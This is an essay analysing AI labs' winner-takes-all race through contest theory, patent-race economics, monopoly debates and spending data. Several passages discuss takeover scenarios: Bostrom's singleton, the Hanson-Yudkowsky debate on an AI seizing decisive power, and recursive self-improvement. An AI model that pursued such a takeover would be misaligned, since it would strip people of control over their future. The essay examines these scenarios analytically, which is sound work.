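# Does winner-takes-all competition in AI lead to stable monopoly or lethal rivalry?

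## What the winner takes, and from whom

Winner-takes-all competition is a contest in which the first or best contestant gets all or nearly all of the reward. In a patent race, the textbook case, two firms can spend the same sum on the same drug, and the one that files a week late gets nothing. Investors, politicians and AI researchers often describe AI development this way. The contestants are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. In October 2026, the International Business Times article *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* compared four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) and noted that none had defined "winning" in a filing.

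They hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a capable person, though researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, described superintelligence in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as AI "far smarter than all humans".

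Whether a winner-takes-all race in AI leads to stable monopoly, lethal rivalry or neither depends a good deal on what the winner takes. Many models of the race treat it as a business contest in which losers forfeit only their investment. On that view, the likely danger is a stable monopoly, in which one firm holds the market and no entrant, rival or government can profitably dislodge it. But contestants may also be willing to fight over such a valuable prize, which could lead to lethal rivalry, in which they deliberately destroy rivals or kill people.

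### What "all" can mean

Most commentary takes the "all" in "winner takes all" to mean the market. According to Mint's *AI boom*, the contest is mostly winner-take-all because of economies of scale and network effects (a product gains value as more people use it), so too many firms are spending to reach a finish line that perhaps two or three will cross. With two or three survivors, no single firm would take the whole market. The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that there is a finish line. In an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *Who’ll Win AI Race?*, he compared frontier models to cars whose top speed keeps rising from 300 miles an hour to 500. The extra speed matters to racing drivers, or in AI to cybersecurity and some research, but hardly at all to everyone else. Yet Furman also observed that the labs' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect from firms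 betting on a "winner-take-most" outcome, like Google's in search.

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts the possible markets by whether AI models become interchangeable and by how much capital a newcomer needs. Where entry is cheap, the market looks like generic drugs if models are interchangeable and splits into specialised niches if they are not. Where entry is costly and models are interchangeable, it resembles the oil business, with a few giants selling the same good. In Gahntz's account, AI becomes a game for Big Tech only where entry is costly and models stay distinct, and even then Big Tech is several companies.

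In a much larger sense, "all" means control over the future. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a secure monopolist answers to courts and tax collectors, but a singleton would have no authority above it. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI might use it to stop others from catching up, and that surveillance and other security technologies might then make the arrangement permanent.

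Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argued that armies, police forces and auditors will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI, and that the leading company could gain unprecedented power as a result. The same essay put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability, so no company holds such a position now.

"All" can also include what the losers already own, and even their lives. A firm that loses a market keeps its buildings and its bank balance, and its staff find other jobs, but a contestant that loses to an unchecked singleton keeps only what the singleton lets it keep. The threat of such losses makes the prize larger, because the prize is the difference between what a contestant would have after winning and after losing. If a firm would earn $100 billion as the winner and $10 billion as the runner-up, it is competing for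 $90 billion. If losing would instead earn it nothing and cost it $50 billion of existing assets, it is competing for $150 billion, although the winner earns no more than before.

### What counts as lethal

Companies usually fail through bankruptcy, and an investment boom makes that more likely. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warned that a railroad-style bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Rivalry that is lethal only in the sense that it bankrupts companies can therefore lead to monopoly.

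Haste can kill people without anybody intending it, and any one racer can create this risk for all of them. Scher told TVW that the median AI researcher in one survey put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at about 10%. The winner would be among the dead, which gives every lab a selfish reason to slow down. But Sharma and Monalisa explained in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that even a lab that recognises the risk may keep up its pace because it expects its rivals to keep up theirs.

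A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant could do better by changing only their own. Every lab racing can be a Nash equilibrium even when each would prefer that they all slowed down, because a lab that slows alone gives up the prize and removes only part of the danger. A rule that binds every lab changes that calculation because no lab has to slow alone.

Rivalry becomes lethal in the strict sense when one contestant deliberately attacks another. Such an attack needs a motive, whereas a disaster that harms everyone can happen by accident. A contestant who fears an accident wants rivals to be careful and may freely share safety research with them, while one who fears being conquered, or hopes to conquer, wants rivals gone. The same race can produce both fears at once, giving contestants reasons both to help their rivals and to eliminate them.

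### Hanson and Yudkowsky on total war

In November 2008, on the blog they then shared, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, argued about whether a winner-takes-all race implies the second fear. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) republishes the exchange as a book.

In his opening post, "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argues that every new technology benefits some people more than others and leaves a few worse off, so anyone can describe it as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war. If people believe that the other side wants total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss, they will stop cooperating and put everything into growth and fighting. Their opponents then have to do the same. Hanson therefore claims that "a total war exists exactly when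 any substantial group believes it exists". The war need not involve shooting at first, because a side may do best by growing quietly and turning its wealth into weapons only at the end.

Big technologies encourage such beliefs because they change who is ahead. Underdogs become hopeful and leaders become afraid, and both feelings grow with the size of the change. Hanson nevertheless thought it was usually a mistake to see competition as war. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom hurt others much by spending their gains. Governments have wasted fortunes on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first, and careless talk of total war could help cause one.

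Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's term "total tech war." He called the scenario "winner take all" and said it implied no combat. The next day, *Singletons Rule OK* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defined a technology as winner-take-all if, other things equal, some local group or machine tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. Whether the holder uses that option, and whether anybody suffers, depends on the holder's goals. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI indifferent to people would seize everything, while other possible minds with the same option would not kill anyone, starve anyone, or tell people how to live.

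Hanson still held that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" is total war, and it hardly matters to the losers whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. He thought a group that announces a plan for its AI to take over the world has declared war on the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that a total war should involve stabbing at least one person in the throat, and that people who write software and shop at supermarkets are not waging one.

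The dispute is partly about words, and there Yudkowsky has the better case, because an option to dominate is different from an attack and an account of monopoly needs to keep them apart. Hanson's point about behaviour is stronger. Rivals can see a winner's option to dominate but not its goals, and they may act on what they see. Hanson later imagined a dozen people around a ring that would make whoever took it all-powerful. Hanson would grab it, expecting to use it better than the next person, and accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him. One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* preferred contending powers "and lots of incidental casualties" to any singleton. One comment is thin evidence, but the reaction is to be expected if Hanson is right, and it answered a post about benevolent singletons.

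### Three technology landscapes

The more useful part of Yudkowsky's reply explained when expectations of war could matter. He distinguished three "landscapes" by how steeply progress rewards whoever is ahead. On a smooth landscape, nobody can dominate, even if all contestants keep their discoveries to themselves. On a somewhat steep one, secrecy lets a leader pull away by compound growth, while sharing leaves the leader with only a small part of total progress. On the third, which has cliffs, contestants may share everything until one further discovery gives its owner the option of taking over. A contestant might also stop sharing, keep following what the others publish and add private advances to it.

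| Landscape | If contestants share | If they keep secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | Nobody dominates | One dominates |
| With cliffs | One can still take over | One can take over |

The outcome depends on what the contestants do, and so on what they expect of each other, only in the middle row. Yudkowsky gave no numbers, so this example of ten labs on the somewhat steep landscape uses invented ones to show the mechanism. If all the labs share, each gets 15. If all keep secrets, one wins 100 and the rest get nothing, so each can expect 10. A lab that keeps secrets while the other nine pool their work falls behind them and gets 8. A lab that shares while the other nine keep secrets gives its work away and gets nothing. Universal sharing and universal secrecy are therefore both Nash equilibria, because a lab that switches alone drops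 from 15 to 8 in the first case and from an expected 10 to zero in the second. Which equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each believes about the others, and a rumour of total war can move them from sharing to secrecy, the worse of the two.

If the example includes a cliff, so that a lab that defects from the pool has an even chance of winning 100, defecting is worth 50 and sharing is worth 15. Expecting peace is then no longer enough to hold the pool together. Yudkowsky placed advanced nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) on the middle landscape and AI on the one with cliffs. If that is right, Hanson's plea to avoid talk of war is harmless but irrelevant.

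Hanson argued that people can make any technology winner-takes-all merely by expecting others to treat it that way, so the claim that AI is winner-takes-all by nature, and more so than any earlier technology, needs a "damn good additional argument". Yudkowsky pointed to self-improvement, since an AI can redesign its own mental architecture, which people cannot do, and each improvement helps with the next. Hanson objected mainly to the speed. He understood the claim to be that one AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude, far faster than competing teams could react. Yudkowsky rejected that figure. He expected some years of ordinary progress before the burst, and said his argument would still hold if the burst lasted two years. Hanson replied that in two years the world might notice the AI and have a year to destroy it.

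Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Hanson had earlier listed factors that narrow the gap (leaked information, shared standards and competitors' need for inputs from one another) and factors that widen it (past wins that make further wins easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices). Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Hanson also granted one historical precedent for a total win, since the present form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

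The closeness of the labs in 2026 fits Hanson's picture of leaks and imitation, but it does not settle the dispute, because the advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast capability grows. A lab three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its pursuer if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. International Business Times reported in October that Anthropic's timeline places recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, in early 2027.

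### What the answer turns on

Much therefore depends on how long a lead lasts and how much the leader cares about distant years. Economists account for the second by discounting, which means counting a later payoff for less than the same payoff today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a monopoly profit of $1 billion a year is worth about $3.8 billion if it lasts five years and $10 billion if it lasts forever. At 2%, the figures are $4.7 billion and $50 billion. Permanence is worth far more to a patient contestant, so a government or founder who thinks in generations may fight harder for a lasting win than a firm that must satisfy its shareholders this year.

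The size of the prize also matters, and it could be smaller or larger than expected. Furman's comparison with fast cars suggests that being best may be worth less each year, while Bostrom's singleton implies a prize that can't be measured in company profits. What the losers keep can matter as much. Runners-up have little reason to risk a fight if they are sure of keeping their property, and perhaps of sharing in the winner's gains, but that restraint is likely to disappear if they expect to lose everything.

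Someone also has to enforce any such assurance or any limit on speed. In September 2026 the heads of the four labs publicly endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slower pace and for outside evaluators with deep access. Critics called the understanding a cartel, according to International Business Times, and the labs kept launching products. TVW reported that the US government lets intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release under a voluntary partnership. Chinese labs are not part of it.

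## How a very large prize drives spending

Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies competitions in which everyone spends resources to win and nobody gets the spending back. Gordon Tullock introduced its standard model in 1980 to describe people competing for a political favour. Economists have since applied it to lawsuits, elections, research and wars. It can be used to answer one narrow question about AI: how much will all the competitors spend if the winner gets a prize worth V and the losers get nothing?

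### The Tullock contest

Each contestant chooses an amount x to spend. Its chance of winning is its own spending raised to the power m, divided by the sum of everyone's spending raised to the same power:

chance of winning = xᵐ / (sum of all contestants' xᵐ)

The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, spending doesn't affect the chance of winning. If one of two firms spends twice as much as the other, it wins 67% of the time when m is 1, 80% when m is 2 and more than 99.9% when m is 10.

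A firm's expected profit is its chance of winning times V, minus what it spends. It should keep spending as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. When N identical firms all spend x, another dollar from one of them raises its chance of winning by m(N−1)/(N²x). Multiplying by V and setting the result equal to one dollar gives the equilibrium:

- each firm spends m(N−1)V/N²
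- all firms together spend m(N−1)V/N

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the same formulas for m up to 1. They also hold for larger m, up to N/(N−1), a limit that is 2 for two firms and 1.5 for three, and falls towards 1 as more firms join. Each firm wins with probability 1/N, so its expected profit is V/N minus its spending. When m is above the limit, this profit is negative, so a firm would do better to spend nothing, and the formulas no longer describe an equilibrium.

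For three firms and a prize of $1 trillion, the results in billions of dollars are:

| Decisiveness (m) | Each firm spends | Total spending | Each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111 | 333 | 222 |
| 1 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 1.5 | 333 | 1,000 | 0 |

With m at 1, a firm that spent $100 billion more than its rivals would raise its chance of winning to 42%, but its expected profit would fall from $111 billion to $98 billion. Spending $100 billion less than its rivals would cut its expected profit to $93 billion. All three firms would be better off if each halved its spending, since each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning.

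Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that contestants spend competing for it. Here it is 67% when m is 1 and 100% when m is 1.5. The share depends on the number of firms and the decisiveness of the contest but not on the size of the prize, V, so doubling the prize doubles the spending.

Above the limit, firms can still reach an equilibrium by choosing their spending at random. In *From Monopoly to Competition*, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) combine earlier results to show that, in such an equilibrium, identical firms that all follow the same strategy expect no profit. Alternatively, one firm may stay out. If m is 1.8, two of the three firms can each spend $450 billion and expect $50 billion in profit, while the third would lose money on average whatever it spent.

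### When the highest spender always wins

As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and the losers pay as well. A firm cannot profit from a predictable bid. If its rival knows it will spend $400 billion, the rival can spend slightly more and take the whole prize. The two could keep outbidding each other up to $1 trillion, where the firm that is behind would rather spend nothing. But then the leader has no reason to spend $1 trillion, and the bidding starts again from a low level.

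Bidders therefore randomise how much they spend. If there are two, each picks an amount between zero and $1 trillion, with all amounts equally likely. A firm that spends $300 billion against such a rival has a 30% chance of winning, so its expected winnings are $300 billion and it makes no profit on average. The same is true of any other amount in that range, so the firm can't do better than to randomise too. Each firm spends $500 billion on average, so together they spend $1 trillion on average, which is the value of the prize. The total varies widely from one contest to another, and half the time it is more than $1 trillion.

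Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that the combined expected spending of two players in a Tullock contest never exceeds the prize in equilibrium, however decisive the contest. Either player can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so neither accepts an expected loss. In an earlier experiment, Millner and Pratt had people compete for $8 with m set at 3. They used the ordinary formula to predict spending of 150% of the prize, but the players spent 84%. Baye and colleagues pointed out that the formula does not apply when m is 3, and that the players' behaviour fitted the correct equilibrium.

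### Spending more than the prize

People often spend more than the theory predicts, though. In the contest experiments that Sheremeta (2013) reviewed in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, the median excess was 72%. If the three firms above overspent by that much with m at 1, they would spend about $1.15 trillion in total, which is more than the prize.

Some of the excess comes from wanting to win for its own sake. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) describes an experiment in which people competed once for a cash prize and once for no prize. Those who spent money to win when there was no prize also spent more than the other participants when there was one. Mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than others also seem to contribute. Laboratory prizes are small, so the 72% figure should not be applied to corporate budgets. The finding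 that spending rose with the size of the prize is more reliable, and it matches what the theory predicts.

Overconfidence can have a similar effect. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models contestants who know what the prize is worth and what their effort costs, but overestimate how much that effort achieves. Together they can spend more than the prize is worth, and overconfidence also draws in more contestants.

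In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another bids a dollar. The first can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other gives up. The other then faces nearly the same choice. Each new bid can look sensible, because the earlier money is gone either way, and the bidding can go well past a dollar. The limit that Baye and colleagues proved doesn't protect bidders once the auction is underway, because it applies to what contestants expect before they start, when they can still avoid a loss by staying out.

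An AI lab that has fallen behind after years of spending may be in a similar position. If it stops, it loses what it has invested. If another $50 billion gives it a 10% chance at $1 trillion, continuing is worth the money, even if the lab would never have entered if it had known the full cost.

### What changes when the prize is enormous

In Tullock's formula, a prize ten times as large leads to ten times the spending. But if the prize is large enough, no contestant can afford the amount the formula predicts. Suppose that each of the three firms can raise only $200 billion and m is 1.5. Together they spend $600 billion instead of $1 trillion, and each expects a profit of $133 billion instead of nothing. The limit makes all three better off, but each still has a strong reason to look for outside money, because spending another dollar would bring it $1.67 in expected winnings.

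Outside funding can push total spending above the value of the prize if the funders bear the losses. Suppose m is 1 and the three firms borrow everything they spend, repaying their lenders without interest if they win and defaulting if they lose. Each firm now spends $400 billion instead of $222 billion, for a total of $1.2 trillion. Each expects to gain $200 billion, while the lenders as a group expect to lose $800 billion. Lenders who foresaw this would refuse to lend or charge very high interest, so the result requires lenders who are too optimistic or expect a government to rescue them.

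A larger prize also attracts more contestants. Corchón considers people who can either enter a contest or earn a steady return elsewhere. If m is 1 and each person could earn $10 billion elsewhere, a $1 trillion prize attracts ten contestants, who together spend 90% of its value competing for it. A $4 trillion prize attracts twenty, who together spend 95%.

That calculation assumes that all the contestants are equally good. If one of three firms needs more money than the other two to make the same progress, it spends less than they do, and it drops out once it needs twice as much. A bigger prize does not bring it back, because its rivals raise their spending in proportion. Sheremeta reports that weaker players in experiments also cut back when they face stronger ones. An enormous prize may therefore attract many firms at first but leave only a few able to keep up.

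### Naudé and Dimitri's race for AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, applied contest theory to AI. In their model, teams invest in research and the winner gets an AGI that dominates all other AI. They changed Tullock's formula by capping each team's chance of success at a, however much it spends. They also added an amount b to the total spending in the denominator to represent the difficulty of the research. A team with no rivals that spends b has half its maximum chance, and it is possible that nobody succeeds.

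The teams also have the unusual goal of maximizing their chance of winning, provided that they do not expect to lose money. Each team therefore keeps investing until total spending reaches the level at which that team only breaks even. Naudé and Dimitri call this level the team's competition coefficient, a/c − b, where c is the cost of a unit of research and the prize is worth 1.

Suppose two teams compete for a $1 trillion prize. For both, b is $100 billion, but the stronger team's maximum chance of success is 50% and the weaker team's is 40%. The stronger team breaks even when total spending is $400 billion, and the weaker team at $300 billion. The stronger team spends $400 billion, which gives it a 40% chance of success and no expected profit. The weaker team would lose money by joining, so it stays out. In general, only the team with the highest coefficient takes part, or several teams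 if they are exactly tied.

The result changes if the stronger team wants profit, because it would spend less to protect its margin. In the example, it would spend only $80 billion, while the weaker team, still determined to win, would spend $220 billion. The weaker team would then have a 22% chance of success and the stronger one 10%. A contestant that cares mainly about winning can therefore have a better chance of success than a more capable one that cares about its returns.

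Naudé and Dimitri also added an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of dominance. In their model, this prize increases investment because it reduces the loss from failure. If the stronger team also had up to a 50% chance of an intermediate result worth $200 billion, it would spend $500 billion instead of $400 billion, and its chance of building the dominant AGI would rise from 40% to about 42%. They still favoured such prizes as a way for governments to steer research, along with a tax on the winner that is higher the less friendly its AGI is. Without the intermediate prize, a tax of 80% or more would stop the stronger team in this example from investing at all.

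The finding that only one team takes part depends heavily on the assumption that teams will spend all their profit to win. In an ordinary Tullock contest, firms of slightly different ability all stay in. Naudé and Dimitri estimated that there were at most about half a dozen serious contenders, which has held up well. As evidence, they cited patent counts dominated by Amazon, IBM and Google, but of those companies only Google is among the three leading labs of 2026.

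### What technology companies are spending

Many of the sums in these examples are now realistic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion, almost exactly what each firm in the three-firm example spends on the entire race. The research firm TrendForce expects nine companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

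Like Furman, the analyst Gil Luria sees the spending as a bet on taking all or most of a market, in this case computing for AI. He said of the four companies that "none of them is willing to lose" (quoted in Day and Bang, 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high*).

The companies are also beginning to reach the limits of their budgets. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported an analyst's forecast that the four would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses bring in. That total already looks low given their plans for 2026 alone. Outside investors have to cover the shortfall, and they will bear some of the loss if the investment fails.

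Nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't work out from the companies' spending how large they think the prize is. If m were 1, four identical firms in a Tullock contest would spend three quarters of the prize in total, so $730 billion of spending would imply a prize of about $970 billion. If m were 0.5, the same spending would imply a prize of nearly $2 trillion.

A more serious problem is that much of this money is not contest spending. A data centre earns revenue from the day it opens, whether or not its owner wins the race. In Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates*, the finance professor Jessica Wachter thought worries about overspending were probably exaggerated. She pointed out that customers already pay for AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI, which in turn pay the cloud companies for computing. The cloud companies can therefore profit even if another company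 wins. Only the spending they would cut if their rivals gave up belongs in Tullock's formula, and their capital budgets do not show how much that is. Both a race for a huge prize and strong sales of AI services would make total spending grow rapidly.

Even with perfect figures, these models could describe only a peaceful race. A contestant's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort. It could raise that share by spending more or by reducing its rivals' effort, but the models allow only spending more. Corchón's examples include wars, but the only cost in them is that of raising an army, and no contestant can use its army to destroy another.

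## Whether a lead turns into a lasting monopoly

Tullock's contest has a single round, but in a research race, contestants can see roughly who is ahead and respond by speeding up, slowing down or quitting. The winner usually has to race again for the next product. Economists developed the theory of patent races partly to find out when an early lead determines who wins.

### More rivals, faster research

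Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each commit a sum of money at the start. That sum sets the firm's chance per year of making the discovery, and the first firm to make it takes the prize. A firm's chance of winning is its own rate of discovery divided by the sum of all the firms' rates, which is Tullock's formula with research speed in place of spending.

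As an example, suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion on the day of the discovery and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm that commits $100 billion would need five years on average, and four times the money would double its speed. In equilibrium:

| Firms | Each commits ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 241 | 27 months |
| 4 | 86 | 344 | 16 months |
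| 8 | 51 | 407 | 11 months |

Each firm spends less as rivals join, because its chance of winning shrinks, but the discovery comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Loury also found that too many firms enter and that each spends more than would be best for all of them together, because no firm counts the harm its spending does to the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition can make research faster than is best for society, while firms take on too few projects that might fail.

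No firm can be ahead in Loury's race, because one that has searched for five years without success is just as likely to find the answer tomorrow as it was on its first day. But AI labs build on their earlier code, data and experience, so a model of their race needs a leader and a laggard.

### When a small lead ends the race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can be enough to keep a rival out of a race. Suppose two labs become more likely to succeed as they gain experience, and the prize would cover one lab's costs but not both labs'. Lab A starts a week before lab B. If both continue, A will at some point have enough experience to expect to break even whether or not B stays in. B, with a week's less experience, will still expect a loss if A stays in. A will not quit from then on, so B must.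 B can foresee this on the first day, so it never starts, even though it would have had almost as good a chance as A of making the discovery.

This argument holds only if the prize is too small to repay both labs' investment. If it would repay both, neither has to quit, regardless of which had the head start. A very large prize can therefore keep both labs in a race that one of them would have quit if the prize were smaller.

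The argument also fails if the laggard can leapfrog the leader, becoming the favourite rather than merely getting lucky. Fudenberg and colleagues described two ways this can happen. If research has stages, a lab with less experience may happen to make the preliminary discovery first, and the former leader then gives up. Or labs may learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so a laggard can catch up before the leader can respond.

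Their model of such delays divides the race into steps. Suppose that in each period a lab can stroll one step for $10 billion or sprint two steps for $30 billion, that it sees its rival's move only afterwards, and that the prize is $100 billion. A lab that is two steps behind quits, and the leader strolls to the finish. If the leader is one step from the finish and the laggard is two, each has to be unpredictable. The laggard would sprint to force a tie if it knew that the leader would stroll, but would quit if it knew that the leader would sprint. In equilibrium, each sprints 40% of the time, and the rest of the time the leader strolls and the laggard quits.

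Doubling the prize to $200 billion makes the labs compete for longer. A lab one step behind now competes even when the leader has five steps to go, whereas before it competed only at the last step. At that last step, the leader sprints 70% of the time and the laggard only 20%, because the leader has more to lose. Fudenberg and colleagues wrote that a larger prize also makes the follower try harder, but their equations imply the opposite here. As the delay shrinks towards zero, a smaller lead is enough to make the laggard quit.

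### Who tries hardest

A race is likely to drift towards monopoly if the leader also works harder than the follower. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader does work harder in a race with uncertain progress, and that both competitors work hardest when they are close. A step forward matters most when two labs are level, because it makes one of them the favourite, and matters little to a lab that has almost won or almost lost. The leader has an extra reason to work, because each step it gains discourages its rival and reduces the effort needed for the rest of the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

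A leader may also invest less once it is ahead. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, described in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), accumulated knowledge keeps producing discoveries even if current spending falls. This lets the leader spend less, and a follower may do best by spending more until it catches up.

Experiments give little support to the prediction that races drift toward monopoly. When volunteers played the Harris and Vickers race in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not outspend followers who were moderately behind, and the race did not approach monopoly as the gap widened. The prediction that competitors try hardest in close races has more support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players made the greatest effort on average when tied. If AI labs behave the same way, a race among equals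 will be the most expensive kind and the hardest to slow.

### Why an incumbent may defend its lead, or rest on it

A monopolist has more to lose from competition than an entrant has to gain. Suppose the monopolist earns $100 billion a year and somebody is about to invent a better product. If the monopolist gets the new product, it will earn $110 billion. If an entrant gets it, the two firms will compete on price, and the entrant will earn $50 billion and the incumbent $30 billion. The incumbent should therefore pay up to $80 billion for each year of exclusive rights to the product, and the entrant only $50 billion. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this reasoning in 1982 to show how a monopolist could outbid every challenger and keep its monopoly indefinitely.

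Suppose instead that the invention makes the old product worthless, so the winner earns $150 billion a year and the loser earns nothing. An entrant gains the full $150 billion by inventing it. An incumbent already earning $100 billion gains only $50 billion if nobody else was about to invent it. Economists call this weaker incentive the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. In an auction for the invention, the threat of losing everything would cancel out the effect. But research is uncertain, and *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) showed that an incumbent may then invest less than a challenger and so lose the patent more often than not.

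Reinganum later extended the model to a series of inventions, each of which makes the last one obsolete. According to Gilbert's survey, the incumbent invests less than any of its challengers in each round, so with four firms its chance of winning the next round is below one in four. The market always has a monopolist, but rarely the same one for long. Gilbert adds that this result depends on the new product displacing the old one. If the old product remains a close substitute, the incumbent can again have reason to invest much more than a newcomer.

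### The case for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run for all its users. One company would spend $6 billion in the first year, while two companies that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion in total. If training cost $5 billion and running the model cost $1 billion, the totals would be $6 billion and $11 billion. The larger training's share of the total cost, the harder it is for a second company to justify entering.

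The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra gave an early and influential warning that a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their work, notes that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year for 15 years, and that a finished model can serve many industries at little extra cost. Early leaders had also secured scarce chips, private data and researchers. Users get used to one system, and what they type can help improve it. A lab with better AI can also use it to develop the next generation, which may put it far ahead of its rivals.

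Korinek and Vipra saw a risk that the AI market would tip towards monopoly or oligopoly, but acknowledged how competitive it was at the time. By October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models.

Such a price war is consistent with natural monopoly. When two firms have already paid for their factories or models, each gains by undercutting the other until the price covers little more than running costs. Neither then recovers its investment, and a third firm that foresees this will not invest. Low prices today could be a sign that competition will last or that most competitors will run out of money.

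### The case against it

Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay. They argue that training costs are small compared with the market that training opens up. They estimate that training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Running the models probably cost several times as much as training them.

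Goldstein and Salib put more weight on how cheaply a follower can nearly match the leader. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train now should cost $125 million in two years. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a lab with a fraction of the leader's budget can build a model that is only somewhat worse. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better model for just over $5 million. As they concede, that figure leaves out the research that made the training run possible, though later imitators do not have to repeat all of it.

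Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines, which released its own model in July 2026, according to Tunguz (2026). Labs can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. This gives them some of the benefit of the rival's research for what it costs to query the model.

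Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data can lock in a leader. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. This method requires good problems and reliable ways of checking answers, which engineers can build without a large user base. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that reinforcement learning has made access to real customers and their tasks more important. Both may be right for different kinds of work. A lab can check mathematics without any users, but it may need customers to learn what a good legal memo or a useful week of office work looks like.

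Customers can also use several models. Some prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for other things, and Goldstein and Salib expect many to keep paying for both. They describe a future where four companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that each keeps only $100 billion in profit. Winning such a market would be worth far less than one might expect from its revenue, because the second-place company would earn nearly as much as the first.

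### Who has led since 2025

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. These are the models that set a new top score on it between April 2025 and April 2026:

| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
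| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

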